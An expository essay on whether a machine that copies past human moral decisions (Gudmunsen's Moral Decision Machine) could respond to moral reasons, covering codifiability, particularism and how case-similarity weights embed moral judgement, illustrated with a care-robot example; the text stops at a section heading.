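# Can a machine that copies past human moral decisions be morally responsive?

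## The copying machine and the terms needed to judge it

The copying machine is a thought experiment in machine ethics, the study of whether artificial systems could make moral decisions and how to build such systems. In it, a computer has a vast record of moral choices that people have made. When the computer faces a choice, it looks for a past situation that matches the present one in every morally relevant respect, then does what the person did. Nobody has given it any moral principles, and it has no feelings about the people it deals with. Even so, with a rich enough record, its conduct might be hard to tell from that of an ordinary decent person. The question is whether something that only repeats other people's decisions could respond to moral reasons at all.

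Gudmunsen (2023) developed a detailed version, which he named the Moral Decision Machine, in his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*. He also made the argument in an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

### How the machine works

Gudmunsen sets his machine in the distant future. Its designers begin by assembling a case base, a stored record of past situations and what people did in them. The record spans centuries of human history and has an entry, or "snapshot", for almost any circumstance. Each snapshot contains empirical facts about the context, the relationships between the people involved, and the role of the person deciding, along with many facts that turn out not to matter. The machine then goes through four steps.

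1. It registers the present situation with sensors, internet searches and its own memory, collecting the same kinds of facts that the snapshots contain.
2. It searches the case base for situations that are relevantly identical, meaning alike in every feature that bears on what ought to be done, whatever else differs.
3. It selects a match.
4. It repeats the response, acting exactly as the person in that snapshot acted.

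When the situation changes significantly, the machine searches the record for a new match. In Gudmunsen's example, it negotiates with a hostage-taker by copying a cautious negotiator from the record. The original hostage-taker surrendered at this point, but the present one refuses, so the machine searches again. The next match may be a negotiator who wants to storm the building at once. Gudmunsen accepts that this would look erratic, but he does not think it would look morally incompetent, because most negotiators respond to roughly the same considerations.

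The snapshots record people's circumstances and conduct, but not the thinking that led from one to the other. Conduct includes talk, so the machine would also explain itself in the words of the person it copies. It does not rate the people in its record, so it will copy a bad negotiator as readily as a good one. The description gives no way to choose between two matching snapshots in which people do opposite things. Because no two situations are exactly alike, the designers also have to set a margin within which differences do not count. Gudmunsen suggests that a driver on the phone and a distracted driver may sometimes be the same case. One of the harder questions about the machine is whether anyone could set that margin without using moral judgement.

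### The care robot

A household example is easier to work with than a siege. Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, imagines a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. The patient refuses, and the robot must either alert his family or leave them out of it. Graff thinks the right choice depends, for instance, on whether the patient seems capable of a rational decision and on how overbearing his relatives are. To sharpen the case, this report adds that the patient has told the robot not to contact his family.

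Now suppose a copying machine controls the robot. It registers which medicine the patient has refused, what may happen if he goes without it, how lucid he sounds, how often his children visit, and that he has asked for privacy. It might find a case in the case base where a district nurse had a patient just like this one. She let the matter drop for the afternoon, came back in the evening with the tablets and a cup of tea, and called nobody. The robot does the same, and it brings tea if the tea mattered.

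A robot could arrive at the same behaviour by quite different routes. It might run a program that applies stated principles. Graff writes the rules of such a program in the form

F₁, …, Fₙ → A

where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. His sample rule tells the robot to alert the family if the patient refuses a medicine and going without it would raise the risk of lethal disease. A program of this kind needs no past cases, because somebody has settled in advance which features count and what follows from them. With only the sample rule to go on, it would ring the family as soon as those two conditions held. The patient's objection would make no difference unless a programmer had thought to add a clause about it. The copying machine has no rule about patients and families, though it does need some standard for what makes two situations match.

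The other route is to train a network on human judgements. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs fit the examples, and the network then runs without consulting them. Graff describes an early case from 2006, when the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students and found that it extended to new examples with some accuracy. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) applied the same general method to the Moral Machine experiment, in which MIT researchers presented people with dilemmas about self-driving cars. A later system, Delphi, learned from a large database of dilemmas with crowdsourced answers. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 Per Cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it agreed with people in over 90 per cent of cases. That figure does not show how often Delphi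 was right, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

If the robot used a model like Delphi, nobody could point to the nurse as the person whose decision it copied. Her decision might have slightly changed the model's settings during training, along with thousands of others, but the robot would never look up her case and do what she did. Gudmunsen blurs this difference when he defends the feasibility of his machine. He cites image recognition and large language models as systems that already search large databases for accurate matches. Once trained, these systems ordinarily don't search a database (unless a language model is given a search tool), so their success is poor evidence that a machine could find the right snapshot in time.

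Writers on machine ethics usually sort designs into top-down ones, which start from principles; bottom-up ones, which start from examples; and hybrids. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) surveys all three and proposes a hybrid for allocating kidneys. The copying machine is closest to the bottom-up designs, since it starts from what people did. But most bottom-up designs are meant to draw general lessons from their examples, and the copying machine draws none.

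### Reasons, agency and responsibility

Philosophers use the word "reason" in two senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on. Gudmunsen borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, in which Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it is going to rain. The expected rain is her motivating reason. If it really is going to rain, and she would rather stay dry, she also has a normative reason. If she has misread the forecast, she still acts for a reason, but no fact about the weather supports what she does. And if rain is coming but she has no idea, she has a normative reason to take an umbrella that plays no part in what she does.

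On Gudmunsen's account, moral reasons typically concern the interests of other people. He wants to stay neutral between moral theories, so he counts anything as a moral reason if it plays a role in a plausible theory. Conformity means doing what moral reasons require, whatever the explanation for doing it. A person can conform without caring about those reasons. For example, a man who helps his neighbour carry a sofa upstairs only so that she will stop asking has still done what he ought to do.

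Moral reasons-responsiveness requires more, namely the capacity to recognise moral reasons across a range of situations and act accordingly. Someone who keeps her friends' secrets but speaks up when one of them is in danger shows this capacity, because her conduct changes when the reasons change. Gudmunsen clarifies that a person who refuses to act on moral reasons, or whom others prevent from acting on them, still has the capacity. It need not extend to every moral reason, and he sets the bar at rough parity with typical human performance. The agent also need not be able to say what the reason was. He imagines a person who cannot speak and who gets things right through "an unreflective but refined process of mimicking others", and he counts that person as responsive.

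This standard is generous, and it comes close to assuming without argument that the machine is morally responsive. A sceptic will want to question the word "recognise" and ask whether a mimic, however refined, recognises anything.

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be judged by moral standards. An adult who parks across a wheelchair ramp is a moral agent, unlike a dog that lies down on it. Gudmunsen holds that moral agency requires adequate responsiveness to moral reasons and the capacity to be responsible for what one does. He treats it as an all-or-nothing status that a person keeps despite behaving badly but can lose through dementia or a coma. Semler, a philosopher at Oxford, instead names four necessary capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that none of them requires consciousness. On her account,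 a machine could be responsive to moral reasons and still not be a moral agent because it did not understand why an act was right.

Someone is morally responsible for an act if they are open to praise or blame for it. The usual conditions are control over the act and some way of knowing its consequences. If a customer warns a waiter about her nut allergy and he still brings her a dish with nuts, he is to blame. He is not to blame if the kitchen gave him the wrong list of ingredients, since he could not have known, or if another guest knocked his arm and tipped the nuts onto her plate. He is a moral agent in all three cases, because moral agency requires only the capacity for responsibility.

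### Three questions to keep apart

These terms let us separate three questions about the care robot that are easy to confuse: whether it does the right thing, whether it responds to moral reasons, and whether it is a responsible agent.

Doing the right thing is a matter of conformity, but past good results don't show that a system conforms reliably. Graff points out that a system may have behaved well so far by luck, because its programming happened to match what morality required. We want to know how it would behave in new situations. He uses the term "functionally moral system" for one that reliably does the right thing over some range of situations without being a full moral agent. The copying machine's reliability depends on whose decisions are in the case base and how good the matching is. We can't judge that reliability from the machine's own account of itself. Graff notes that we take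 people's ability to cite appropriate moral reasons as a sign of competence. But the robot would copy the nurse's reasons along with everything else it took from her, so its fluency is evidence of her competence but not yet of its own.

Even if the robot was right to leave the family alone, we can still ask whether it responded to the patient's wish for privacy or only to the fact that a nurse in a similar position made no call. Gudmunsen holds that the machine does respond to moral reasons, because those reasons rest on the facts that its search picks up. On his view, though, the robot would not be to blame if the patient died in the night, provided that deferring wholesale to other people's moral decisions undermines autonomy, as he is inclined to think.

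So his machine is responsive but not responsible, and that combination is coherent. In people, too, doing right, responding to moral reasons and being responsible don't always occur together. The man with the sofa did the right thing without responding to a moral reason. The driver on the wheelchair ramp did wrong, but he is able to respond to moral reasons and is plainly responsible. A six-year-old who comforts a crying classmate does right and arguably responds to a moral reason, but few people would hold her responsible as they would an adult.

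### The argument that the machine is meant to answer

Gudmunsen devised the Moral Decision Machine as a counterexample, mainly to an argument that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published in 2015. He presents the argument as follows.

1. Morality is not codifiable: no set of universal rules would let a morally uneducated person act competently in every situation.
2. Responding adequately to moral reasons therefore takes moral judgement.
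3. Machines cannot exercise moral judgement. Gudmunsen ties this step to a remark by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, that what computers do must be "either arbitrary or strictly rulelike".
4. So machines cannot respond adequately to moral reasons.

He has in mind a second group of sceptics, who think machines lack some property that responsiveness requires, such as emotions, consciousness, a biological body or an evolutionary history.

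Gudmunsen grants for the sake of argument that morality is uncodifiable. He describes a machine that reproduces what people with judgement did, without applying moral principles or acting at random. If that machine responds adequately to moral reasons, the conclusion that machines cannot do so is false. Either the judgement it takes from the record counts as its own, or a machine can respond adequately without judgement. The same reasoning applies to emotions and the other supposed requirements: either the machine has them in the relevant sense, or it does not need them. The argument requires only that such a machine be possible, not that anyone be able to build it.

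The conclusion depends on that "if". A defender of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can say that the nurse exercised all the judgement, or that the rules have only moved into the standard for matching cases, where they are harder to see. The three concede that their argument fails if morality turns out to be codifiable.

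## Codification: must moral judgement be reducible to rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, had weapons in mind rather than care robots. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, that better engineering could never remove. A complaint about poor sensors lapses once somebody builds good ones, but they thought that an objection about moral judgement would not. The argument that Gudmunsen set out to answer has this core:

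1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion follows if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises. The three define it by what a morally uneducated person could do with universal rules. They argue mostly for the claim about morality. They say much less to support the weaker claim, about machines, which they seem to think is obvious from the way people program computers.

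### Why any code might go wrong

The best-known argument that moral judgement cannot be codified is in John McDowell's 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". McDowell drew on Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than the subject allows, and thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". McDowell claims that however subtly someone writes down rules for everything virtue requires, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

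The care robot's sample rule, to ring the family when a patient refuses medicine, shows how this might happen. A programmer adds a clause for the patient who has asked for privacy. Then another patient asks for privacy while feverish and confused, so the clause needs an exception. The next patient is just as confused, but the relative on his contact list is the one he has been hiding his bank card from. Each repair makes sense once somebody has seen the case, but the existing rules don't determine which repair to make, so the programmer has to use an ability that isn't in the rules.

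Martha Nussbaum gives a reason to think the repairs would never end. As Graff explains her view, a rule must cover more than one situation, so it has to mention features that can recur, and much of what matters between people does not recur. A friendship has its own history, and part of being a good friend is treating the other person as irreplaceable. A programmer might try a broader rule, such as ringing the family if they are appropriately concerned about the patient. Graff replies that the robot would then need rules for recognising every sign of concern, which can show in a tone of voice, in how often someone visits and in countless other ways.

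Public bodies have had the same problem. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most cases came from innocent administrative errors. Graff accepts that the scandal had complex causes, but he cites parliamentarians and journalists who blamed it partly on checklists and algorithms that left officials too little freedom to consider individual cases. It is hard to write a rule that distinguishes an honest mistake on a form from fraud.

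Codes do better in some other areas. Most countries use checklists or decision trees for triage in disasters, when there are more casualties than staff can treat, and people may well want those decisions to be impersonal. Uncodifiability is a claim about morality as a whole, so parts of morality may still be codifiable.

McDowell's claim that every code gets some case wrong also allows for a code that very rarely fails, since such cases might come up only once in a century. A long enough code might match typical human performance, which is all that Gudmunsen asks for, and still have counterexamples. Graff considers a similar objection and answers that we can correct people in a way that we can't correct a rule-based machine. When a friend points out something a person has overlooked, that person applies the lesson to other cases. Programmers can only give the machine another rule, which removes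 one fault but doesn't improve its general sensitivity. The copying machine would be in much the same position, since its designers could correct it only by changing the case base or the standard for matching.

### Particularism is a stronger claim

Graff warns against confusing uncodifiability with particularism, the view, mostly associated with Jonathan Dancy, that moral reasoning requires no principles. Someone who thinks morality is uncodifiable denies only that a set of principles could be complete. Nussbaum, for example, leaves some room for rules, provided that the person using them can tell whether and how they apply.

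Particularists usually appeal to the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that favours an act in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. A promise to do something is normally a reason to do it, but may be no reason at all if a blackmailer extracted it. Holism alone does not rule out principles, because a principle could list the conditions under which a promise counts, though the list might be very long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version of particularism is that there may be some moral principles, but good moral thinking does not depend on them. On this version, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need, and relying on them could lead her into error.

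Purves and colleagues need only the weaker claim, which lets them draw on a wide range of philosophers. Besides McDowell and Dancy, they cite John Stuart Mill, who thought nobody could frame rules of conduct that never need exceptions. They cite W. D. Ross, who thought an agent with conflicting duties can only study the situation until she forms a considered opinion about which is more pressing. They also quote Samuel Scheffler's remark that even someone with a moral decision procedure would need moral sensitivity, perception and imagination to apply it.

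Mill is an odd source for Purves and colleagues to cite in support of uncodifiability, because on his theory a single principle about promoting happiness settles which acts are right. He did deny that people could get by with exceptionless rules of conduct, but that supports at most the claim that there are no rules people could apply without judgement. If a computer could somehow work out the effects of every act on everyone's happiness, it would get every verdict right by Mill's standard. He therefore gives no reason to rule out a procedure that produces the right answers.

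### Rules, programs and tables

Codifying morality could mean three different things. It could mean writing down usable rules, a finite list of general principles that someone with no moral education could apply correctly. It could mean writing a finite program that takes a description of any situation and returns the right verdict. Such a program might consist mostly of numbers set by training and contain no moral principle that anyone could find. Or it could mean writing a complete table, with a row for every possible case and the right verdict beside it.

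Some arithmetic shows how much these differ. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features could bear on whether the robot should ring the family. The complete table then has 2²⁰ rows, or 1,048,576. The sample rule mentions only two features, the refusal and the lethal risk, so it settles in one line all 2¹⁸ (262,144) rows in which both are present. An exception for patients who object removes half of those rows from the rule's scope. With 300 features the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no case base could hold them all.

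A table may also have no useful summary. We can write its verdicts as a column of 1,048,576 ones and zeros, with a one for "ring" and a zero for "don't". Programs more than ten digits shorter than the column could produce fewer than one in a thousand of the possible columns, because there are too few such programs. If moral verdicts were as patternless as most of these columns, morality would be uncodifiable in a very strong sense, but McDowell's examples don't show that they are.

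The three senses partly overlap. A finite table is also a finite program, since a computer can look up the row. It is also a finite set of rules, each covering exactly one situation, though nobody would call those general principles. The copying machine combines a table with a program. Its case base is a partial table of what people did, whether or not it was right, and its matching step is a program that extends the table to new situations.

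Even a complete table might leave out some features of the cases it covers. Stuart Hampshire thought that no description in general terms could exhaust the features of a situation, and every row has to describe its case. Graff sees a similar problem with the examples that engineers use to train networks. A nurse's decision may depend partly on memories she shares with the patient, and a programmer can hardly put all of those into a training example.

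### A change of meaning between the premises

The argument fares differently depending on what "codifiable" means.

| Meaning of "codifiable" | Does a machine need it for moral judgement? | Does morality lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable rules | Doubtful, since trained networks work without them | Probably, if McDowell is right |
| A finite program | Plausibly, since every digital computer runs one | McDowell's argument does not show this |
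| A complete table | No, since a machine could generalise from an incomplete one | Probably, if situations vary without end |

None of these meanings makes both premises secure. The claim about machines is most plausible when it is about programs, but McDowell's case for the claim about morality is about usable rules.

Purves and colleagues use both meanings. Their definition mentions a morally uneducated person, so it concerns usable rules. But Robert Louden says moral theorists believe that the correct method "involves a computational decision procedure", and in a note Purves and colleagues equate the need for moral judgement with the denial of that view. That sounds like a claim about programs. They also quote Margaret Little, who says that nobody can state the context on which moral meaning depends in "finite or helpful" form. A description can be finite without being helpful. The settings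 of a trained network are finite, and they might be all that a machine needs, even though they wouldn't help a person wondering what to do.

Even usable rules might not be enough for a machine. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following laws and other abstract rules is harder than it looks, because there are many kinds of rule, words vary in meaning, and applying a rule can depend on an agent's reasoning as a whole. The morally uneducated person in the definition already speaks a language and understands ordinary life, but a computer with a list of rules may do neither.

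The change of meaning would be harmless if a program could reach the right verdicts only by applying usable rules. Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus for this link between programs and rules.

### Dreyfus and the rules that computers follow

Dreyfus doubted what he called the epistemic assumption of artificial intelligence, that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour by using a system of formalised rules. Purves and colleagues apply his doubt to moral deliberation. If everything a computer does is either arbitrary or strictly rulelike, then it can only act arbitrarily in cases its rules do not cover.

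Digital computers follow strict rules in one sense. A trained network produces its answers by multiplying and adding numbers according to fixed instructions. But those instructions cover only arithmetic, so a computer can follow them strictly without having any rules about patients, promises or privacy. Similarly, a cyclist's body obeys the laws of physics, but she doesn't consult them to ride. Dreyfus therefore needs the further claim that such a process cannot produce skilled behaviour, which is at least partly a matter for experiment.

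Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, thinks the experiments have gone the other way and that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser depend on an outdated picture of AI. He points to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, two of the world's best Go players. On Cogley's account, a network that learns chess becomes sensitive to considerations such as the safety of the king. These guide its choice of moves, and feedback can modify them, but the network doesn't store them as sentences. Cogley extends the idea to moral decisions using Noah Goodall's proposal for self-driving cars. Engineers would train a network on real and simulated crashes and near misses, and people would score the possible actions as more or less morally correct. Cogley suggests doing the same with battlefield recordings.

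Go is a favourable test case because its rules determine who has won. In Goodall's scheme, the only standard is what the human scorers think, so the network could learn their mistakes along with their good sense. Cogley also expects military robots to be competent only within their own domain, much as AlphaGo can't play chess, and he says such robots are a long way off. His evidence counts against Dreyfus's idea that a computer can respond only to what somebody has spelled out in rules, but it doesn't establish that any network has moral judgement.

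The argument also applies to machine learning programs that infer explicit principles from sample cases. Graff points out that these programs merely replace pre-programmed rules with learned ones. If no set of moral principles can be complete, neither a person nor a computer can write a complete one. Networks are a better counterexample because they don't need to produce principles.

Purves and colleagues could reply that no list of achievements by existing systems matters. They accept that their claims about morality and machines might be false, but maintain that, if true, they hold for all future AI and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". This is a good answer to the complaint that their objection depends on current technology, but it doesn't help against someone who thinks the claim about machines is false. Because that claim covers every possible machine, not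 just current ones, one possible exception is enough to refute it.

Besides the copying machine, critics have suggested a computer that simulates a human brain closely enough to reproduce its decisions, without anyone having to write moral rules for it. Purves and colleagues reply that only a small minority are confident this could be done, and they cite arguments by philosophers of mind, including John Searle. But Searle argues that a program manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean, which would not stop a simulated nurse from reaching the same verdicts as the real one. One could still object that the simulation would not understand its verdicts, but that objection does not depend on whether moral judgement can be reduced to rules.

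Even a sound argument against machine judgement would not show that machines behave worse than people. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from mistakes of fact and mistakes in carrying out a decision, and they allow that machines may make fewer of the last two kinds. A weapon with no moral judgement might then hit fewer wrong targets than a soldier who has it, which is one reason they add a separate argument about acting for the right reasons.

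### Is there a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenge particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In their example, someone learns that an act involved breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then hears that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that the act was right. When she later finds out that many more people died as a result, she returns to her original judgement. She could describe the facts that changed her verdict without using moral words.

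The argument from patterns can be set out as follows.

1. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They go on to apply these words to new cases, and largely agree with one another when they do.
3. They could not do this if no pattern in the describable facts connected the right acts.
4. So there is such a pattern.

The column of ones and zeros gives the argument some force. If the verdicts were scattered at random, a child who had learned ten thousand of them could only guess the next one, and children do much better than that. But a pattern need not be a rule that anyone can state. Most English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to write down the grammar of English. So the argument supports the existence of something like a finite program, but leaves open whether there are usable rules. It is also compatible with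 holism, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept, because a pattern can include features that count for a verdict in some combinations and against it in others.

Dancy took up the problem in his 1999 paper "Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?" Graff lists him among the philosophers who have suggested that artificial neural networks may solve the problem of moral learning. A network can extend what it has learned to new examples without being given a principle, so perhaps people can too. This is a good answer to generalists, who hold that rational moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles. It is less effective against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because a network that correctly sorts acts from their descriptions has found a pattern in those descriptions, even if the pattern is hard to put into words.

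A particularist could reply that right acts have nothing in common except at the moral level. Little, for instance, holds that the moral is "shapeless" with respect to the descriptive. On this view, someone who already has a moral outlook can see what cruel acts share, but nobody could pick them out from a neutral description. This makes it puzzling how children acquire that outlook. Nate Jackson (2016) agrees that particularism would face a serious objection if it could not explain moral education, and he draws on John Dewey's ideas about education to look for an explanation.

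McDowell instead draws on Wittgenstein, who observed that people mostly continue a set of examples in the same way, even though any finite set can be continued in indefinitely many ways. Graff traces this agreement to a shared biology and upbringing. A child already tends to look where an adult points and to comfort what the adult comforts. When she does wrong, someone may ask how she would feel if it happened to her. So what she learns from examples depends partly on the responses she shares with her teachers.

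A machine might find a different pattern in the same examples than a person would. Graff imagines that the care robot learns to stop a patient on a strict gluten-free diet from ordering bread. A person would see that the purpose was to protect the patient's health. The robot might only learn to react to anything that looks like bread, and so keep interfering when gluten-free loaves become available. It could have made no mistakes until then. Graff accepts that a network could in principle do as well as a good human agent, but he thinks we could not reliably predict this.

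If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a machine that stores cases and no rules holds a sample of a real pattern, and a good enough matching method could follow that pattern in new situations. Gudmunsen would then have conceded more than he had to. Morality might have a finite program even if it had no usable rules, and the copying machine would be a cumbersome way of approximating that program.

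If there is no pattern in the describable facts, the machine has a much bigger problem. It could safely copy a good decision from an exact duplicate of the new situation, since nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But it will never find an exact duplicate, and in any other case a difference that never mattered in the record might matter now. So even with an enormous store of decisions, the machine would have no good reason to extend any of them to a new situation.

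Gudmunsen's argument works best if the truth lies between these views, and morality has a pattern that people can learn but cannot turn into usable rules. Then McDowell is right about codes, but a machine may still be able to reach the right verdicts. Since the copying machine draws no general lessons from its cases, its standard for matching cases would have to make up for their absence. That standard can't be an ordinary list of moral principles, because the same problem about codes would apply to it.

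### Moral judgement without a code in people

The case for uncodifiability rests on how people make moral decisions. McDowell and Nussbaum describe adults who act well without a complete set of rules. Nussbaum compares their skill to playing jazz, and Hampshire compares it to translating a text. David Wiggins uses Gilbert Ryle's notion of knowing how, which a person can have without being able to state what the task requires. Cogley suspects that much human moral judgement works like his networks. People don't have to deliberate about whether abusing a puppy is wrong before they recoil at the thought of someone doing it.

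If people exercise moral judgement without a code, lacking a code cannot by itself disqualify a machine. Purves and colleagues need to identify something else that people have and machines never could. They mention several candidates, including conscious experience, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they don't choose between them. A sceptic who could show that judgement requires one of these, and that no machine could have it, would not need the argument about codes.

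The comparison with people removes one objection to the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine is morally responsive, since a thermostat has no moral code either. When the district nurse decides not to ring the family, she may be unable to name a rule she followed, and her colleagues won't think less of her for it. They can still ask what would have changed her mind, and judge from her answer whether she had noticed what mattered. The care robot could also answer if its case base included someone who had faced the same question.

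## Relevant similarity: when two situations count as morally the same

No two situations are identical. The district nurse's patient and the care robot's patient live at different addresses, have different wallpaper and refuse their tablets on different days. The copying machine has to ignore these differences while responding to others, so whether two situations count as "relevantly identical" depends almost entirely on what "relevantly" means.

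Gudmunsen compares a relevantly similar situation to a close parallel world. The people there would be different, but they would have similar looks, abilities and histories, and the place would share whatever features mattered. In his hostage example, the machine takes in the number of entrances, the media interest and the time, 2am. But in answering the objection that the record would have to be impossibly large, he says that moral reasons often depend on few facts. Most people think killing is wrong in almost all circumstances, for example, so few details of the circumstances matter. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A past siege with the same entrances, hour and press interest will be very rare. It is easy to find a past case in which somebody might be killed, but a negotiator couldn't use it to decide whether to wait or storm the building.

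The designers set a margin for ignoring differences, which is meant to settle when two situations count as morally the same. Gudmunsen wants the margin wide enough to keep the record manageable, but narrow enough for most people to agree that it captures every morally relevant difference. That is a sensible test of the finished machine, but it relies on people who can already tell which differences are morally relevant, and the machine has to work without their help.

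### Rules, sensitivity or a learned measure

The designers could write rules that state which features matter, but then they again face the problem of codifying morality. They could give the machine a moral sensitivity of its own, but that assumes it can have the capacity in dispute. Or they could train it to measure how alike two situations are, but then someone would have to show that the measure tracks the right features.

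The case for rules is stronger than this suggests, because a list of features that can matter is not a moral code. Someone may know that pain, consent and promises matter without knowing what to do when they conflict. The designers could write such a list, require a new situation to match a past case on every item, and leave the verdict to the people who decided that case. The part of morality that nobody can codify would then stay in the case base, as Gudmunsen wants.

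The list seems impossible to complete. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, observe that when we see an injured person in the street, we recognise at once that the injury matters and disregard the day of the week and the person's clothes. Yet the day of the week would matter to the care robot's decision if the doctor's surgery had just closed for the weekend, and the patient's clothes would matter if he were standing in the garden in his pyjamas in January. Any list short enough to write down will probably omit something that matters in some situation. If the list included everything that could matter, the machine would find almost no past cases that matched.

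Somebody also has to interpret the items used to compare cases. Schieman discusses a rule in the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. The rule could restrict a great deal or hardly anything, depending on how strictly one reads "reasonable." A robot that matches cases on "serious danger" or "overbearing family" faces the same difficulty. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that any rule the designers added to define "serious danger" would itself need interpreting.

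Moral sensitivity would avoid all this, because people who have it don't need a list. The nurse simply notices that her patient is frightened of his son. But the sceptic denies that a machine could do this, and a machine that could do it would have little need to copy the nurse's decisions. Gudmunsen also can't appeal to moral sensitivity, because he calls his machine "morally blind" and says it can respond to moral reasons only by deferring to people.

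A defender might reply that it takes less judgement to see that two cases are alike than to decide either. A student nurse may realise that today's patient is in the same position as yesterday's before she knows what to do for either. But she still has to recognise that the refused tablets are relevant and the wallpaper isn't, and recognising what is relevant is a large part of moral judgement. Gudmunsen says that the person in the record made the original judgement, while the machine does "a considerable amount of the framing". If framing includes working out what is relevant, the machine is doing some of the judging.

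A learned measure of similarity looks more promising. Engineers could train a network on pairs of situations that people had judged morally alike or different, then have it score new pairs. Nobody would have to write rules of relevance or assume that the network already had a moral sense. The network would depend on human judgement during training, but people also learn from others what matters. But it might pick up features that only happened to occur alongside the relevant ones in its examples.

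### Four features and two past cases

A small example shows how much depends on how we measure similarity. Suppose the robot records four features of each situation, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Patient competent | Privacy requested | Danger serious | Family overbearing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | To be decided |
| Past case A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Told nobody |
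| Past case B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Called the family |

The simplest measure of distance counts the features on which two cases differ. The new case differs from A only in the danger, so the distance is 1. It differs from B in the patient's competence and in his request for privacy, so the distance is 2. A is nearer, so the robot copies the decision made in A and tells nobody.

Now suppose the designers decide that a difference in danger should count three times as much as any other. The distance to A rises to 3 and the distance to B stays at 2, so the robot calls the family, even though neither the patient nor the record has changed.

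We can put this more generally. Let *c*, *p* and *d* be the weights on competence, privacy and danger. The distance to A is *d* and the distance to B is *c* + *p*, so the robot keeps quiet only if

*d* < *c* + *p*

To choose the weights, the designers must decide whether serious danger matters more than a competent patient's wish for privacy. That is what the robot was supposed to learn from the nurse. Once they have decided, the two past cases add very little.

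Equal weights don't avoid the problem. Suppose the designers replace "danger serious" with three questions: whether the patient could die, whether he could end up in hospital, and whether it could happen tonight. The answers are all yes in the new case and in B, and all no in A. Every feature now has a weight of 1, but the distance to A is 3, so the robot calls the family. The designers may have thought they were only describing the danger in more detail.

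A list of features also omits how they are connected. It may include the fact that the family is overbearing but not whether the overbearing son is the one who answers the phone. Some programs are designed to capture these connections. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes one, MoralDM, whose extended version matches the corresponding parts of two cases before scoring their similarity.

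### Why one set of weights is not enough

If the holism of reasons is true, there may be no correct weights for the designers to find by trial and error. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* retells a story of Plato's about a friend who has lent you a knife. He hammers on your door, hysterical, and demands it back so that he can kill a man who has upset him. A large case base would contain thousands of cases in which people asked for their belongings and got them. The new case might match those in everything except what the owner intends to do, and that one difference should outweigh all the similarities. In another case, the owner's plans may not matter. If he wants his lawnmower back, for example, it makes no difference whether he intends to mow the front lawn or the back.

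The care robot example shows where fixed weights fail. Suppose two situations count as relevantly identical when the weighted distance between them is at most some margin *m*.

1. Take two competent patients in little danger, (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0). Only the first has asked for privacy. His request matters, so these cases must not match, and *p* must be greater than *m*.
2. Take two delirious patients in serious danger, (0,1,1,0) and (0,0,1,0). Again, only the first has asked for privacy. Suppose that his request counts for nothing in this condition. These cases should match, so *p* must be no greater than *m*.
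3. No value of *p* can be both.

Changing the other weights does not help, since the patients in each pair differ only in the request for privacy.

The designers could fix this by adding a combined feature, "a competent patient asked for privacy", which differs between the competent patients but not between the delirious ones. They could give it a large weight and the request alone a small one. But other features may interact in the same way. Thirty features form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and over a billion combinations of all sizes. If the designers gave each combination its own weight, they would need about as many weights as there are possible situations, so they could just as easily write down a verdict for each situation.

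Researchers who test language models have noticed a similar difficulty. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a road map by Haas and colleagues lists "moral multidimensionality" among the main obstacles to measuring moral competence, because competence depends on many interacting considerations.

Some measures of likeness are compatible with holism. A trained network can let the importance of one feature depend on the others without anybody listing the combinations, and most of the billion combinations may never matter. Holism would also not be a problem if a past case matched the new one on every feature, since the features would then be in the same combination. It becomes a problem when the nearest past case is not a close match and the machine has to judge how much the differences matter.

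### When nothing matches

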